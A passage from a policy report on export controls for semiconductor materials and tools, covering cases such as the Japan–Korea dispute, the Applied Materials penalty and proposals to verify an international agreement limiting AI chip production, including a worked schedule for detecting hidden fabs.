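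In the longer term, Korean companies changed where they bought their materials. The Korean government helped affected companies and promoted domestic production of materials they had been buying from Japan. Purchases of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell steeply as Korean firms supplied more of the high-purity grades themselves. Japan had tightened its licences to learn more about where the material went, but it could learn nothing about material that Korean companies made and sold at home. A chip agreement that made licences slow or unpredictable would give buyers the same reason to find suppliers outside the agreement.

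South Korea filed its WTO complaint in September 2019 and limited it to the three materials. It later suspended the case for talks, but The Japan Times (2020) reports that it revived the complaint on 2 June 2020, saying Japan had shown no willingness to settle. Lee's *Japan's Export Restrictions WTO Dispute Rekindled... Government Requests Panel Establishment* reports that on 18 June South Korea formally asked for an expert panel to hear the case. The WTO agreed in July. Japan's main defence was that governments everywhere license dual-use goods in this way.

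The panel never ruled on that argument. In March 2023 South Korea halted the proceedings while the two governments tried to repair relations. After talks from 14 to 16 March, Japan agreed to lift the restrictions on all three materials and South Korea agreed to withdraw its complaint, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Unlocks Three Key Semiconductor Materials... South Korea "Withdraws WTO Complaint"*. Japan had required individual licences for about three years and eight months.

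Japan never disclosed the incidents behind its decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the licences stopped any diversion. Export officials have good reasons to keep company records secret, but secrecy makes it hard to answer a charge that they are using controls for political ends. Under a chip agreement, an inspection body that both governments trusted could examine the invoices privately and report whether they supported the accusation.

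### Pressure gauges under borrowed licences

American prosecutors filed a complaint against Qiang Hu on 18 May 2012, and agents arrested him four days later during a business trip to Massachusetts. He was the sales manager at the Shanghai office of MKS Instruments, an American company that makes pressure gauges. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China* (2012), the United States controls these gauges because enrichment plants use them with gas centrifuges.

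The complaint alleged that from 2007 Hu and others had sent thousands of gauges to unauthorised buyers in China. Some shipments used licences issued to genuine MKS customers, and others used licences obtained in a front company's name. MKS was not a target of the investigation. Hu later pleaded guilty, and the gauges were worth more than $6.5 million, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*.

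The gauges therefore left the United States with licences that looked valid. Where the licence named a genuine customer, an official who checked the company's business and its need for gauges would have found nothing wrong, and the papers did not show that the gauges had gone to somebody else. Export Law Blog's *PRC Citizen Arrested For Manometer Exports* (2012), which describes the affidavit supporting the complaint, reports that Hu allegedly used quantities left on existing licences.

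Asking the named customer how many gauges it had received could have exposed this. Suppose an exporter recorded shipping all 100 gauges allowed under a licence, but the customer had received only 60. Comparing the two totals is two-sided reporting between companies instead of governments, and each mismatch would identify one seller and one buyer. This check would not work for the front company, which could confirm every delivery. Officials would have needed to visit its address or find out whether it had any use for so many gauges. The affidavit valued the front company's share of the shipments at $4.5 million.

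Convenience appears to have been part of the motive. In emails to customers and associates, Hu suggested that licences were too slow and expensive for buyers who wanted only a few gauges. Export Law Blog notes that the affidavit did not claim that the real buyers would have been refused licences, with one odd exception. That was a Hong Kong company on the American government's Unverified List, which requires exporters to take extra care but does not automatically rule out a sale.

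Many of the real buyers may therefore have been ordinary factories. The false papers still matter, because a government that does not know who has the gauges cannot tell an ordinary factory from an enrichment plant. If a chip agreement required a long application for every small order of spare parts, it would tempt sellers to falsify papers too, making its records of honest fabs less reliable.

In 2013 American prosecutors charged another Chinese national, named Cheng, with conspiring to send MKS gauges to Iran between 2009 and 2012. He pleaded guilty in December 2015 and received a nine-year sentence, according to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods*. The US Attorney said he had supplied more than 1,000 gauges. The Wisconsin Project reports that the case also implicated the MKS office in Shanghai.

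The Justice Department's announcement of Hu's arrest does not explain how the investigation began. The evidence that Export Law Blog describes came largely from emails, which identified customers missing from the licences. In the Iranian case, a public photograph also showed President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad standing beside MKS gauges on centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. It showed where some of the gauges had gone, but not who had sold them. The licence files alone would not have identified the missing customers or shown that gauges had reached Natanz.

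### Purity, grade and quantity as dividing lines

Purity could separate chip materials from ordinary ones better than it separates weapons uses of chemicals from civilian ones. A chip list could cover hydrogen fluoride only above a high minimum purity, which would exempt glassworks and metal finishers. The Australia Group sets no such minimum, and adding one would exempt the lower grades that concern the group, so governments would need a separate entry for chips.

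A buyer can get around controls on high-purity grades by importing a lower grade and purifying it. The growth of Korean production shows that a country with a strong chemical industry can learn to make high-purity material within a few years. The Convention's Schedule 2 rules suggest a partial answer, because they count purification as processing and require large processors to file declarations. For a chip list, monitoring the companies that purify gases and acids might be more useful than monitoring the much larger number that sell ordinary grades.

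Controlling photoresists by grade worked well because sellers know whether a resist is for EUV lithography, and officials in Japan had to review only a few applications. A technical description is not useful for the gauges, because the same instrument can work in a fab or an enrichment plant. Tightening the accuracy limit would exempt some buyers for each use. When declared and hidden fabs need the same goods, the delivery address matters more than the specification.

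The quantity ordered is useful mainly when officials know how much the buyer needs. Hu's customers often wanted only a few gauges, so a licence exemption for small orders might have made his shipments lawful without making their destinations any clearer. Onodera's comparison of the amount ordered with the amount used in production is a better test, but it requires good data from the factory. A 1% error in accounting for Korea's 2018 consumption would have been about 368 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride, which might be enough to hide a small fab's purchases.

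Checking each factory separately would reduce the error, but a chipmaker would have to reveal how much of each material it uses per wafer, which it may consider a trade secret. Gauges and other parts are easier to check because officials can count them.

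## End-use rules for chipmaking tools and materials since 2022

Controls on hydrogen fluoride and pressure gauges apply to chipmakers only because weapons programmes can use the same goods. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China because of the chips the equipment produces. The Netherlands and Japan, home to ASML and Tokyo Electron, added controls in 2023. Exporters in all three countries therefore already work with lists of chip inputs. But these lists are meant to keep China behind in advanced chips, and China has no part in running them.

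### What triggers a licence

An exporter may need a licence because of the machine, the factory it is going to or the company that is buying it.

Control lists identify machines by technical properties, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Dual-Use List does. EUV lithography tools are the clearest case, and ASML has never shipped one to China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The next most capable tools, immersion lithography machines, project deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. The Netherlands requires licences for certain models, according to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026). Japan's 2023 list covered 23 types of equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition and etching.

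American rules also depend on what the receiving factory makes. In the October 2022 version, a Chinese fab counted as advanced if it made any of the following:

- logic chips, such as processors, of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, of the 18-nanometre generation or newer;
- NAND, the memory that keeps data without power, with 128 or more layers.

An exporter that knew its goods were going to a fab making certain types of chip needed a licence even for items that no list described, including ordinary spare parts. This is a catch-all control in which the forbidden end use is making those chips.

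The third trigger is the buyer's presence on the American government's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. Since December 2020 the list has included Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker.

| Trigger | Example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's properties | Certain immersion lithography tools | Models just outside the limits |
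| The fab's products | NAND with 128 or more layers | A fab can move to newer chips after the tools arrive |
| The buyer's name | SMIC | Affiliates and front companies that are not on the list |

Only the first trigger would help much against a hidden fab, whose owner would order under another name and claim to make older chips. Officials could still compare the claim with the order. An order for an EUV tool would contradict it, because a factory that makes chips for washing machines has no use for one. An order for etching tools would tell them much less, because fabs making both older and newer chips buy them.

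### Three governments, three sets of rules

The American, Japanese and Dutch control lists differ. In October 2025 the US House Select Committee on the CCP reported that these differences had let foreign toolmakers sell to some Chinese firms that American companies could not supply (Reuters, *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*, 2025). The committee's report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, found that the rules barred sales of advanced deep ultraviolet tools only to particular Chinese companies. More than half of the immersion tools that ASML sold in 2024 went to China.

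The committee wanted to ban sales of whole categories of tools to China instead of sales to particular buyers. A country-wide licence requirement would also be better for tracking, even if officials approved most applications, because it would create a record of every listed tool that entered the country. A rule covering only named companies creates records only for buyers already under suspicion.

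U.S. senators from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. The bill would give the U.S. government 150 days, or up to 240 with an extension, to persuade allies to adopt restrictions comparable to American ones. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to certain equipment made by foreign companies, although Zhang notes that the Senate version attaches conditions to this requirement.

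The Dutch government opposes the bill. Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November 2026 that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it", according to *Roundup* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. He also said that the plan to attach the bill to the annual defence budget law had made it much more likely to pass. The bill had not become law by the end of November. Four years after the first American rules, these close allies still disagreed about which tools to control and who should decide. Negotiators of a chip agreement would have to settle the same questions with China taking part.

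### Spare parts and repairs

A lithography tool needs replacement parts, software updates and visits from engineers for as long as it runs. The October 2022 rules stopped American citizens and companies from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, but they did not apply to Dutch engineers working on Dutch machines. The MATCH Act would require licences for repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese facilities, and officials would normally deny the licences.

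Cutting off maintenance could matter more than banning new machines. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough deep ultraviolet tools for three years of expansion. It also reports that without ASML's maintenance, the share of working chips from Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, but gives no source for this estimate. Chinese engineers would presumably learn to do more repairs themselves, so the effect might be smaller or slower.

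Service records would also help inspectors, because an engineer's visit shows where a machine is and whether it is running, while a licence shows only where it was supposed to go. If the owner of a tool stopped asking for help, inspectors could check whether it had scrapped the tool, learned to repair it or moved it to a place where foreign engineers were not welcome. A ban on servicing would end engineers' visits, so controls meant to weaken a country's fabs can also make them harder to observe.

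### Thirty-eight billion dollars of equipment

The House committee found that Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from the five largest toolmakers (ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA). That was 66% more than in 2022, when the controls began, and nearly 39% of the five companies' combined sales, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Caixin Global's *US House panel urges tighter curbs on chip equipment exports to China* (2025) reports that China accounted for as much as 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials.

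These figures cover equipment of every kind, most of which companies could sell lawfully, and do not separate out items on a control list. They therefore do not establish that the controls leak, though they are sometimes read as evidence of it. The controls may even have caused some of the growth, since buyers who expect a ban have good reason to order early.

Five Chinese companies that Washington had restricted over their military ties, including SMIC and YMTC, were among the top 30 customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, according to The Standard's *US report says European giant others sell to Chinese military linked companies*. Much of this trade had official approval. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List with a permissive licensing policy and then granted licences for chipmaking equipment. As with Iraq in the 1980s, officials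 knew who the buyer was when they approved the sales.

Witnesses at a November 2025 House hearing pointed to weak allied controls, weak enforcement and staff shortages at BIS, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025).

### Yearly approvals for Samsung and SK Hynix

The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix own fabs in China that depend on American tools. For years they held validated end-user status, an American authorisation. Once a committee from several government departments had vetted a factory, suppliers could ship eligible goods to it without individual licences. Each authorisation named the site and the goods, according to BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025).

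BIS withdrew this status from both companies effective 31 December 2025, along with an entry for Intel's former fab in Dalian, which SK Hynix had bought. *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost the status for its Nanjing fab on the same date, and quotes BIS describing the system as a "Biden-era loophole".

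BIS expected the removal of the three entries to add about 1,000 licence applications a year. It allowed half an hour for each, which is probably enough to fill in the form but not to gather the supporting evidence.

American officials proposed a yearly "site license" in September 2025 so that Samsung and SK Hynix would not need a licence for every delivery, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Annual China Chip Supply Permits for Samsung, Hynix* (2025). The Tribune's *US proposes new annual approval system for Samsung, SK Hynix semiconductor equipment* reports that each company would submit a detailed list of the equipment, components and materials its fabs needed for the year. TrendForce adds that the approval would specify quantities and that anything beyond them would need a separate licence.

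The United States granted Samsung and SK Hynix yearly licences for 2026, according to Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China*. The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports* reports that the licence for Dalian limited the quantity of equipment. BIS had said it would let the companies keep their existing fabs running but did not expect to approve equipment for expanding or upgrading them.

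This control comes closest of the current ones to what inspectors looking for a hidden fab would want, because a factory must say in advance how much it will use. If two fabs have the same tools and output, but one lists 1,000 replacement parts for its etching tools and the other lists 1,500, the second may have worse maintenance or may be supplying somebody else. Officials could ask about the difference before approving the order. With lists from enough fabs, they could estimate normal consumption for each type of tool. The customs figures that Japan and South Korea argued over in 2019 were too coarse for that.

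The lists cover only goods under American jurisdiction, so they could leave out many Japanese photoresists and Dutch spare parts. The companies prepare the lists themselves, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that an outside inspector checks them against the factory's stores.

A cap on the number of machines may not reveal a change in what a fab makes, because a company can replace old tools with the same number of better ones. Samsung is converting its Xi'an fab from NAND with about 200 layers to NAND with 286, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. One source said Samsung planned to make 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a month a year later. SK Hynix aims to go from 192 layers to at least 240 at Dalian. Samsung said its upgrade followed American rules and added no capacity.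 Reuters could not determine how far officials had licensed the equipment for either upgrade. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether BIS relaxed its stated policy or the companies found a way to upgrade within it.

SK Hynix has also asked to install more American tools in a partly empty fab building at Dalian. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to invest about $45 billion in two plants in New York and has argued that extra production in China would help pay for them. In early November 2026 American officials were still holding up the approval and were also negotiating with SK Hynix over the 2027 licence to keep the existing fab running, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*.

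Inspectors would also want to know about a half-empty clean room, since its owner could expand production there much faster than on a new site. But the talks over Dalian are about investment as well as security. An inspection body would lose credibility if a company could improve its chances of approval by building a factory in the right country.

### Fifty-four ion implanters for SMIC

The best-documented breach involved Applied Materials, one of the world's largest toolmakers, and its South Korean subsidiary. The machines at issue were ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 tools of various kinds from the company for about $1.4 billion, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. Most of those tools needed no licence at the time.

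On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials by letter that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain goods, including ion implanters. The company had been preparing for such a rule since the spring. It began building implanters partly in Massachusetts and sent them, with nearly all the parts needed to finish them, to South Korea for final assembly and testing. Its Korean subsidiary then shipped them to SMIC. The day after the letter arrived, a manager told staff to "go into hyper drive" on the Korean plan.

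Applied Materials meanwhile applied for licences to ship directly from Massachusetts. Its trade staff believed that the Korean route needed no licence because enough work took place in Korea to make the implanters foreign goods. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block when a shipment passed their checklist. BIS ruled that the staff's test for foreign origin came from customs law and did not apply under the export rules, so the implanters had remained American.

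BIS's order lists 54 completed shipments between March 2021 and June 2022 and two attempted ones, worth about $126 million in total. Press reports relayed by TrendForce describe these as 56 illegal shipments. The company admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the goods. It must also complete two audits of its exports to China, and it faces a three-year export ban if it fails to pay or to submit the audits. According to BIS (2026), the compliance staff and senior managers responsible have left the company.

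BIS did not say in its order or announcement what first drew its attention to the case. The case had been under criminal investigation, and much of the evidence in the order comes from internal emails that the company handed over. Much of the evidence against the gauge salesman Qiang Hu also came from emails.

The company built the machines for SMIC from the start and delivered them there, so this was strictly an unlicensed shipment rather than diversion. A fairly simple comparison of South Korea's export records with BIS's licence files could have revealed it. The export records should have contained dozens of implanters bound for SMIC, and BIS had no licence on file for any of them. Journalists found the Belgian isopropanol by the same method. The check would have required Korean customs officers to record each machine's American origin or maker, and somebody to compare the two sets of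 files.

The penalty was large but may not have been enough to deter the company. Applied Materials expected to lose $112–150 million a year if it could not sell implanters to SMIC, so the penalty equalled about two years of those sales. The company estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year. The penalty also came three and a half years after the last attempted shipment. Managers were worried about foreign competitors, who were telling SMIC that they could deliver at once. Nuclear suppliers notify one another of refused sales to prevent this kind of undercutting.

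BIS rejected the customs test without setting a clear standard for when a tool counts as foreign-made, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs’ Substantial Transformation Test*. Whether a tool is foreign-made would matter less if every country that assembled the tools had the same control list, because South Korea would then have required a license for the final shipment either way. The drafters of that list would still have to decide when a crate of modules counts as an implanter.

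### China's rare earth rules

China also has end-use rules. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and other products, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift. The motors in chipmaking tools contain such magnets. Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of these metals. In October 2025, China added five more and, for the first time, extended its controls to foreign products made with Chinese rare earths.

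Under the Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 61, of 9 October 2025, certain foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if listed Chinese rare earth materials made up 0.1% or more of their value. A $1,000 magnet containing one dollar's worth of these materials would meet that threshold. The general American threshold for foreign goods, which BIS restates in the Applied Materials order, is 25% controlled American content.

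Officials would decide case by case on applications where the end use was developing or making one of the following:

- logic chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer;
- memory chips with 256 or more layers;
- the production equipment, test equipment or materials for such chips;
- artificial intelligence with potential military uses.

An applicant therefore had to know what its customer would make. A magnet supplier in Germany might have had to ask a toolmaker which generation of chips its machines were for, and the toolmaker might not have known which fab would buy them. An end-use rule is easiest to apply to a material that goes straight into a fab, because an applicant has to guess the end use of a material that passes through several factories first.

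The controls on foreign-made goods, the widest part of these rules, are untested. They were due to start on 1 December 2025, but in November China suspended the October package for a year after President Xi Jinping met President Trump in South Korea. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was to expire, the ministry extended it to 10 January 2027 without giving other details, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The April 2025 licences were never suspended.

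China also restricted several chip materials. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and began stricter reviews of end users and end uses for graphite. It suspended these measures in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that exporters still need licences for the minerals and that the ban on sales to American military users remains.

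The suspensions show that both governments treat these controls as bargaining tools. This makes the controls a poor basis for monitoring, which depends on an unbroken record. If a treaty list lapsed for a year, a hidden fab could stock up during that time.

The American and Chinese thresholds also differ. A fab making 200-layer NAND is advanced under the American rule of 2022 but not under the Chinese one. The two governments separately set similar thresholds for advanced logic chips. Negotiators could start from those, although neither government chose its threshold to identify which chips would be dangerous in a secret AI programme.

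### Records that only the seller keeps

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the exporting and importing governments both report a sale, and Iraq had to notify the United Nations of its purchases of listed goods. Chip controls create records only on the seller's side. China does not tell the Netherlands which immersion tools arrived, and it has no reason to, since the Dutch would use that information to decide what to withhold next. American chipmakers likewise would not want to tell Beijing which of their products need Chinese rare earths.

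A licence also permits a sale without showing whether the goods were delivered. In November 2026 another House committee took the unusual step of publishing licence data for AI chips. The Commerce Department had approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. It was not clear how many had been shipped, and Nvidia said it had stopped sending one of the models concerned. Importers' declarations would show how many chips had been delivered, provided the importers were honest.

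American, Dutch and Japanese officials know a good deal about the tools that enter China's fabs, and Chinese officials could learn a good deal about the materials that enter fabs elsewhere. If governments gave both sides' files on these tools and materials to one inspection body, it would have the beginnings of a worldwide register of fabs. They would be unlikely to share them while each side was using its files to hold back the other.

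Controls of this kind also encourage buyers to stop importing. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argued in October 2026 that the MATCH Act's restrictions would speed up China's development of competing tools. ASML stands to lose sales, so he has an interest in making this argument, but South Korea's response to Japan's 2019 licence requirements supports him. A treaty list would give declared fabs less reason to stop importing, as long as they could count on getting licences.

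## Proposals to track chip production, with a worked schedule of inputs

Governments that control exports of chipmaking goods already hold useful records of what fabs buy, but each uses them against its rivals. Several researchers want an international body to hold such records and use them to check compliance with an agreement on AI. As of December 2026, no international agreement limits chip production. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, acknowledged in its 2025 draft treaty that governments lacked the political will to adopt such a treaty. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) still describes verification as something for the future.

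### What each proposal would watch

Most proposals follow finished chips more closely than the goods used to make them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Six would track chip production, but only three include fab inspections and only two include export controls on fab equipment.

Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of AI chip plants and of "key inputs" to production. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging until it was installed in a declared data centre. Any plant whose output they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The commentary suggests starting with EUV lithography tools and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

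Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but selling chipmaking equipment would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council would weigh the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. MIRI reasons that an AI chip is useful for only a few years but a tool can make chips for much longer, so a country could join, build up its fabs and then withdraw. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor tools, which would give them a reason to join, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 condition gives buyers a reason to accept safeguards.

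The draft does not restrict trade between members in equipment for making advanced chips other than AI chips. This is a serious gap, because the same etching tool can cut patterns for a phone processor or an AI chip. A member government planning a secret AI fab could order tools for a fictional phone-chip factory without asking the Council. Closing the gap would mean tracking every leading-edge tool, whatever the buyer says it is for.

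Baker describes a system in which states report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and do the same for the machines that make them. He presents it as a demonstration that nuclear methods could work, not as a recommendation. He considers three ways to produce chips secretly:

- A declared fab could under-report its output, so inspectors would install instruments on its machines and watch what it buys.
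- A declared fab could hide extra machines, so inspectors would check the building against its declared design.
- A state could build an undeclared fab, so other governments would look for construction by satellite, monitor suppliers' sales and request challenge inspections.

Only the last set of checks would find a hidden fab, and it depends more on suppliers' records than nuclear inspection does. Baker points out that centrifuges making bomb-grade uranium scatter particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and he sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

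*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes searching customs data for imports of hardware, equipment or raw materials that far exceed what a region's declared facilities need. Inspectors inside a fab could also estimate its maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines. The paper's model for inspection is the OPCW. For customs analysis it cites Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme that checks buyers of American arms before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Checks after delivery might have exposed the gauges that Qiang Hu shipped under other customers' licences. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a country could avoid customs analysis by making chips locally or using older ones.

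Harack, Trager and colleagues focus mainly on what data centres compute in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford University's Martin School. They propose verifying hardware at supply-chain choke points such as fabs, drawing on inspections under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. They concede that secret production would make an accounting based on known chips misleading. Their partial answer is that the more money and skilled people a country puts into declared production, the less it has for secret production. In a large economy, a shortage of experienced engineers would probably limit secret production more than a shortage of money.

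*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives EUV machines and silicon wafers as examples of goods to restrict. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for tracing chipmaking tools and components through the supply chain, with declarations and inspections under a body that could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency or the OPCW.

| Proposal | Inputs under watch | Chemical or nuclear feature |
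|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Equipment for AI chips, especially EUV tools; high-bandwidth memory | Conditions on transfers, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group; challenge inspections |
| Baker | Chipmaking machines and suppliers' sales | Nuclear accounting and design checks; challenge inspections |
| Wasil and colleagues | Imports of equipment and raw materials; lithography machines in fabs | OPCW industry inspections |
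| Harack and colleagues | Mostly finished chips, checked at choke points | Limited-access inspections from nuclear arms control |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Chipmaking tools and components | Declarations to a body like the Agency or the OPCW |

MIRI leaves the exact definitions of chips, plants and relevant hardware to a future annex. Writing those definitions would be much of the difficulty, as it was for the drafters of the Schedules.

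### Vaynman and Volpe on dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two properties strongly affect how hard a technology is to control by agreement. One is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and the other is how far it has spread through the economy and the armed forces.

When a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, inspectors have to examine both closely. If the technology is also widespread, close examination reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement, so governments are less willing to allow it. Agreement is therefore least likely for such technologies, and verification is easiest for those whose uses look different and which few organisations have.

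Under a chip agreement, inspectors would need to distinguish production in a declared fab from production in a hidden one. The machines would be identical, so inspectors would have to rely on addresses, serial numbers and quantities. Chip inputs differ much more in how widely they are used, from EUV tools to bulk gases, than in how easily their uses can be told apart. Vaynman and Volpe's argument therefore favours tracking a few inputs closely over tracking a long list.

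Leading-edge fabs are a harder case. There are few of them, but they make chips for phones and servers as well as AI, so an inspector might learn about many customers unconnected with the agreement. Harack and colleagues give a similar reason why the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system: inspectors would have had to collect information on the civilian biotechnology industry, including trade secrets.

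Harack and colleagues also object that Vaynman and Volpe, who were pessimistic about verifying AI agreements, did not consider technology that can confirm a fact without revealing the data behind it. The objection is stronger for data centres than for fabs, because cryptography can protect the contents of a computation but cannot stop a visitor from seeing which machines a chipmaker has installed.

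### A schedule in three tiers

The schedule below illustrates what an annex on inputs might contain. No government or researcher has proposed it, and its thresholds are assumptions. It assumes that governments have also set up a register of every fab, with its address and the serial numbers of its main tools.

| | Tier one | Tier two | Tier three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Leading-edge fabs buy at least 95% of what makers sell | Specialised goods with other buyers, which officials can follow by machine or batch | Goods that fabs or other industries buy in bulk |
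| Examples | EUV lithography tools and photoresists | Etching and deposition tools, immersion lithography tools, other photoresists, spare parts | Silicon wafers, gases, wet chemicals |
| Threshold | None | Every tool; materials and parts above what a fab needs for 1,000 wafers a month | Yearly trade between two countries above 10,000 wafers or 100 tonnes of a chemical |
| Who reports | Seller and buyer, before shipment and on arrival | Seller and buyer, every quarter, with the delivery address | Exporting and importing governments, once a year |
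| Follow-up | Inspection if an item is missing or its address is not on the register | Questions within a month, then an inspection if the answers don't fit | A letter if the two totals differ by more than 2% |

Tier one copies the two notices that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for Schedule 1 chemicals. It could also adopt the presumption about unreported items from Iraq's import system, since a fab operator is very unlikely to overlook buying an EUV tool.

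Tier two also requires exporters to report the delivery address, as they do under the Additional Protocol. Its threshold for materials is set in wafers rather than weight, because a litre of photoresist and a litre of solvent are enough to process very different numbers of wafers. Officials would need to know how much of each material is used per wafer, which they could estimate from declared fabs.

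Tier three works much like Schedule 3, except that it defines a discrepancy by percentage so that it doesn't flag the largest honest traders almost every year. Wafers are the hardest input to assign to a tier. Almost all the buyers are chipmakers, which is a reason to put wafers in tier two, but fabs buy so many that governments would probably start by tracking totals.

### A hidden fab starting 5,000 wafers a month

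Suppose a government that has joined the agreement helps hide a fab that starts 5,000 wafers a month, or 60,000 a year. If each wafer yielded 30 working AI processors, the fab would make 1.8 million a year. That is about 9% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that the research group Epoch AI has counted worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The agreement would need to catch a fab of this size.

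If the fab used EUV lithography and each wafer needed 20 exposures, it would need 100,000 exposures a month. One tool making 1,500 a day would make about 45,000 a month, so the fab would need three. ASML would report each sale, so the buyer would have to either give an address that was not on the register or claim that the tools were in a declared fab, where an inspector could look for them. The fab would also need about 2,400 litres of EUV photoresist a year if each coat used two millilitres. Tier one would very probably reveal this fab before it made a chip.

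A fab could avoid tier one by using older immersion lithography, which takes more steps to make the finest patterns. Detection would then depend on tier two. MIRI notes that China's emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.

Etching tools show how tier two would work. If each wafer went through 100 etching steps, the fab would need 500,000 steps a month, or about 42 tools at 12,000 steps each. If the country imported 1,000 etching tools that year and clerks made mistakes in the records for 1% of them, investigators would have about ten innocent mismatches and 42 suspicious ones, each with a seller and a serial number. They could check all 52 in a few weeks.

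A careful government would instead have its declared fabs order the extra tools, report them honestly and then move them. The seller's and buyer's reports would match, as they do in any diversion, so only a visit could reveal the problem. If inspectors checked a random tenth of the etching tools reported at the declared fabs, they would have about a 99% chance of picking at least one of the 42 missing ones (1 − 0.9⁴²). That assumes nobody could return a tool before the inspection or copy its serial plate. A missing tool could have an innocent explanation, such as an unreported resale, but inspectors would know which sales to look into next.

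Tier three would miss the fab. Suppose the country imports 5 million wafers a year, and the two governments' totals typically differ by 2%, or 100,000 wafers, because of late shipments and clerical errors. The 60,000 wafers that the hidden fab buys are 1.2% of the trade. Even if the importing government left all of them out of its declaration, the gap would be smaller than the usual error and would not trigger a letter. A fixed limit of 50,000 wafers would catch the fab, but it would also flag the country in most years when its declarations were honest.

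Adding several years together would make hidden purchases easier to detect, but only slowly. If honest errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, the typical error in the running total would grow with the square root of the number of years, while the hidden purchases would grow in direct proportion to the years. The hidden total would take about eleven years to reach twice the typical error. If one government consistently counted wafers differently from its partners, adding years together would not help.

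The same tier would work much better in a country with a small chip industry. If the country imported 500,000 wafers, the usual error would be 10,000, and the hidden fab's purchases would be six times that error. The Belgian isopropanol stood out for the same reason.

| How the fab gets its inputs | Tier one | Tier two | Tier three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys EUV and other tools in its own name | Registers it | Registers it | Misses it |
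| Uses imported immersion tools, without EUV | Misses it | Registers it | Misses it |
| Gets tools through declared fabs | Registers it after an inspection | Registers it after an inspection | Misses it |
| Uses only undeclared tools made at home | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Governments could improve the result for wafers by tracking boxes instead of totals. Makers usually ship large wafers in boxes of 25, so 5 million wafers would fill 200,000 boxes. A 2% error rate would leave 4,000 boxes unmatched, possibly including the fab's 2,400, but officials could check each one against its invoice. This would put wafers in tier two, though it would require far more reports.

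### Tools made at home or bought early

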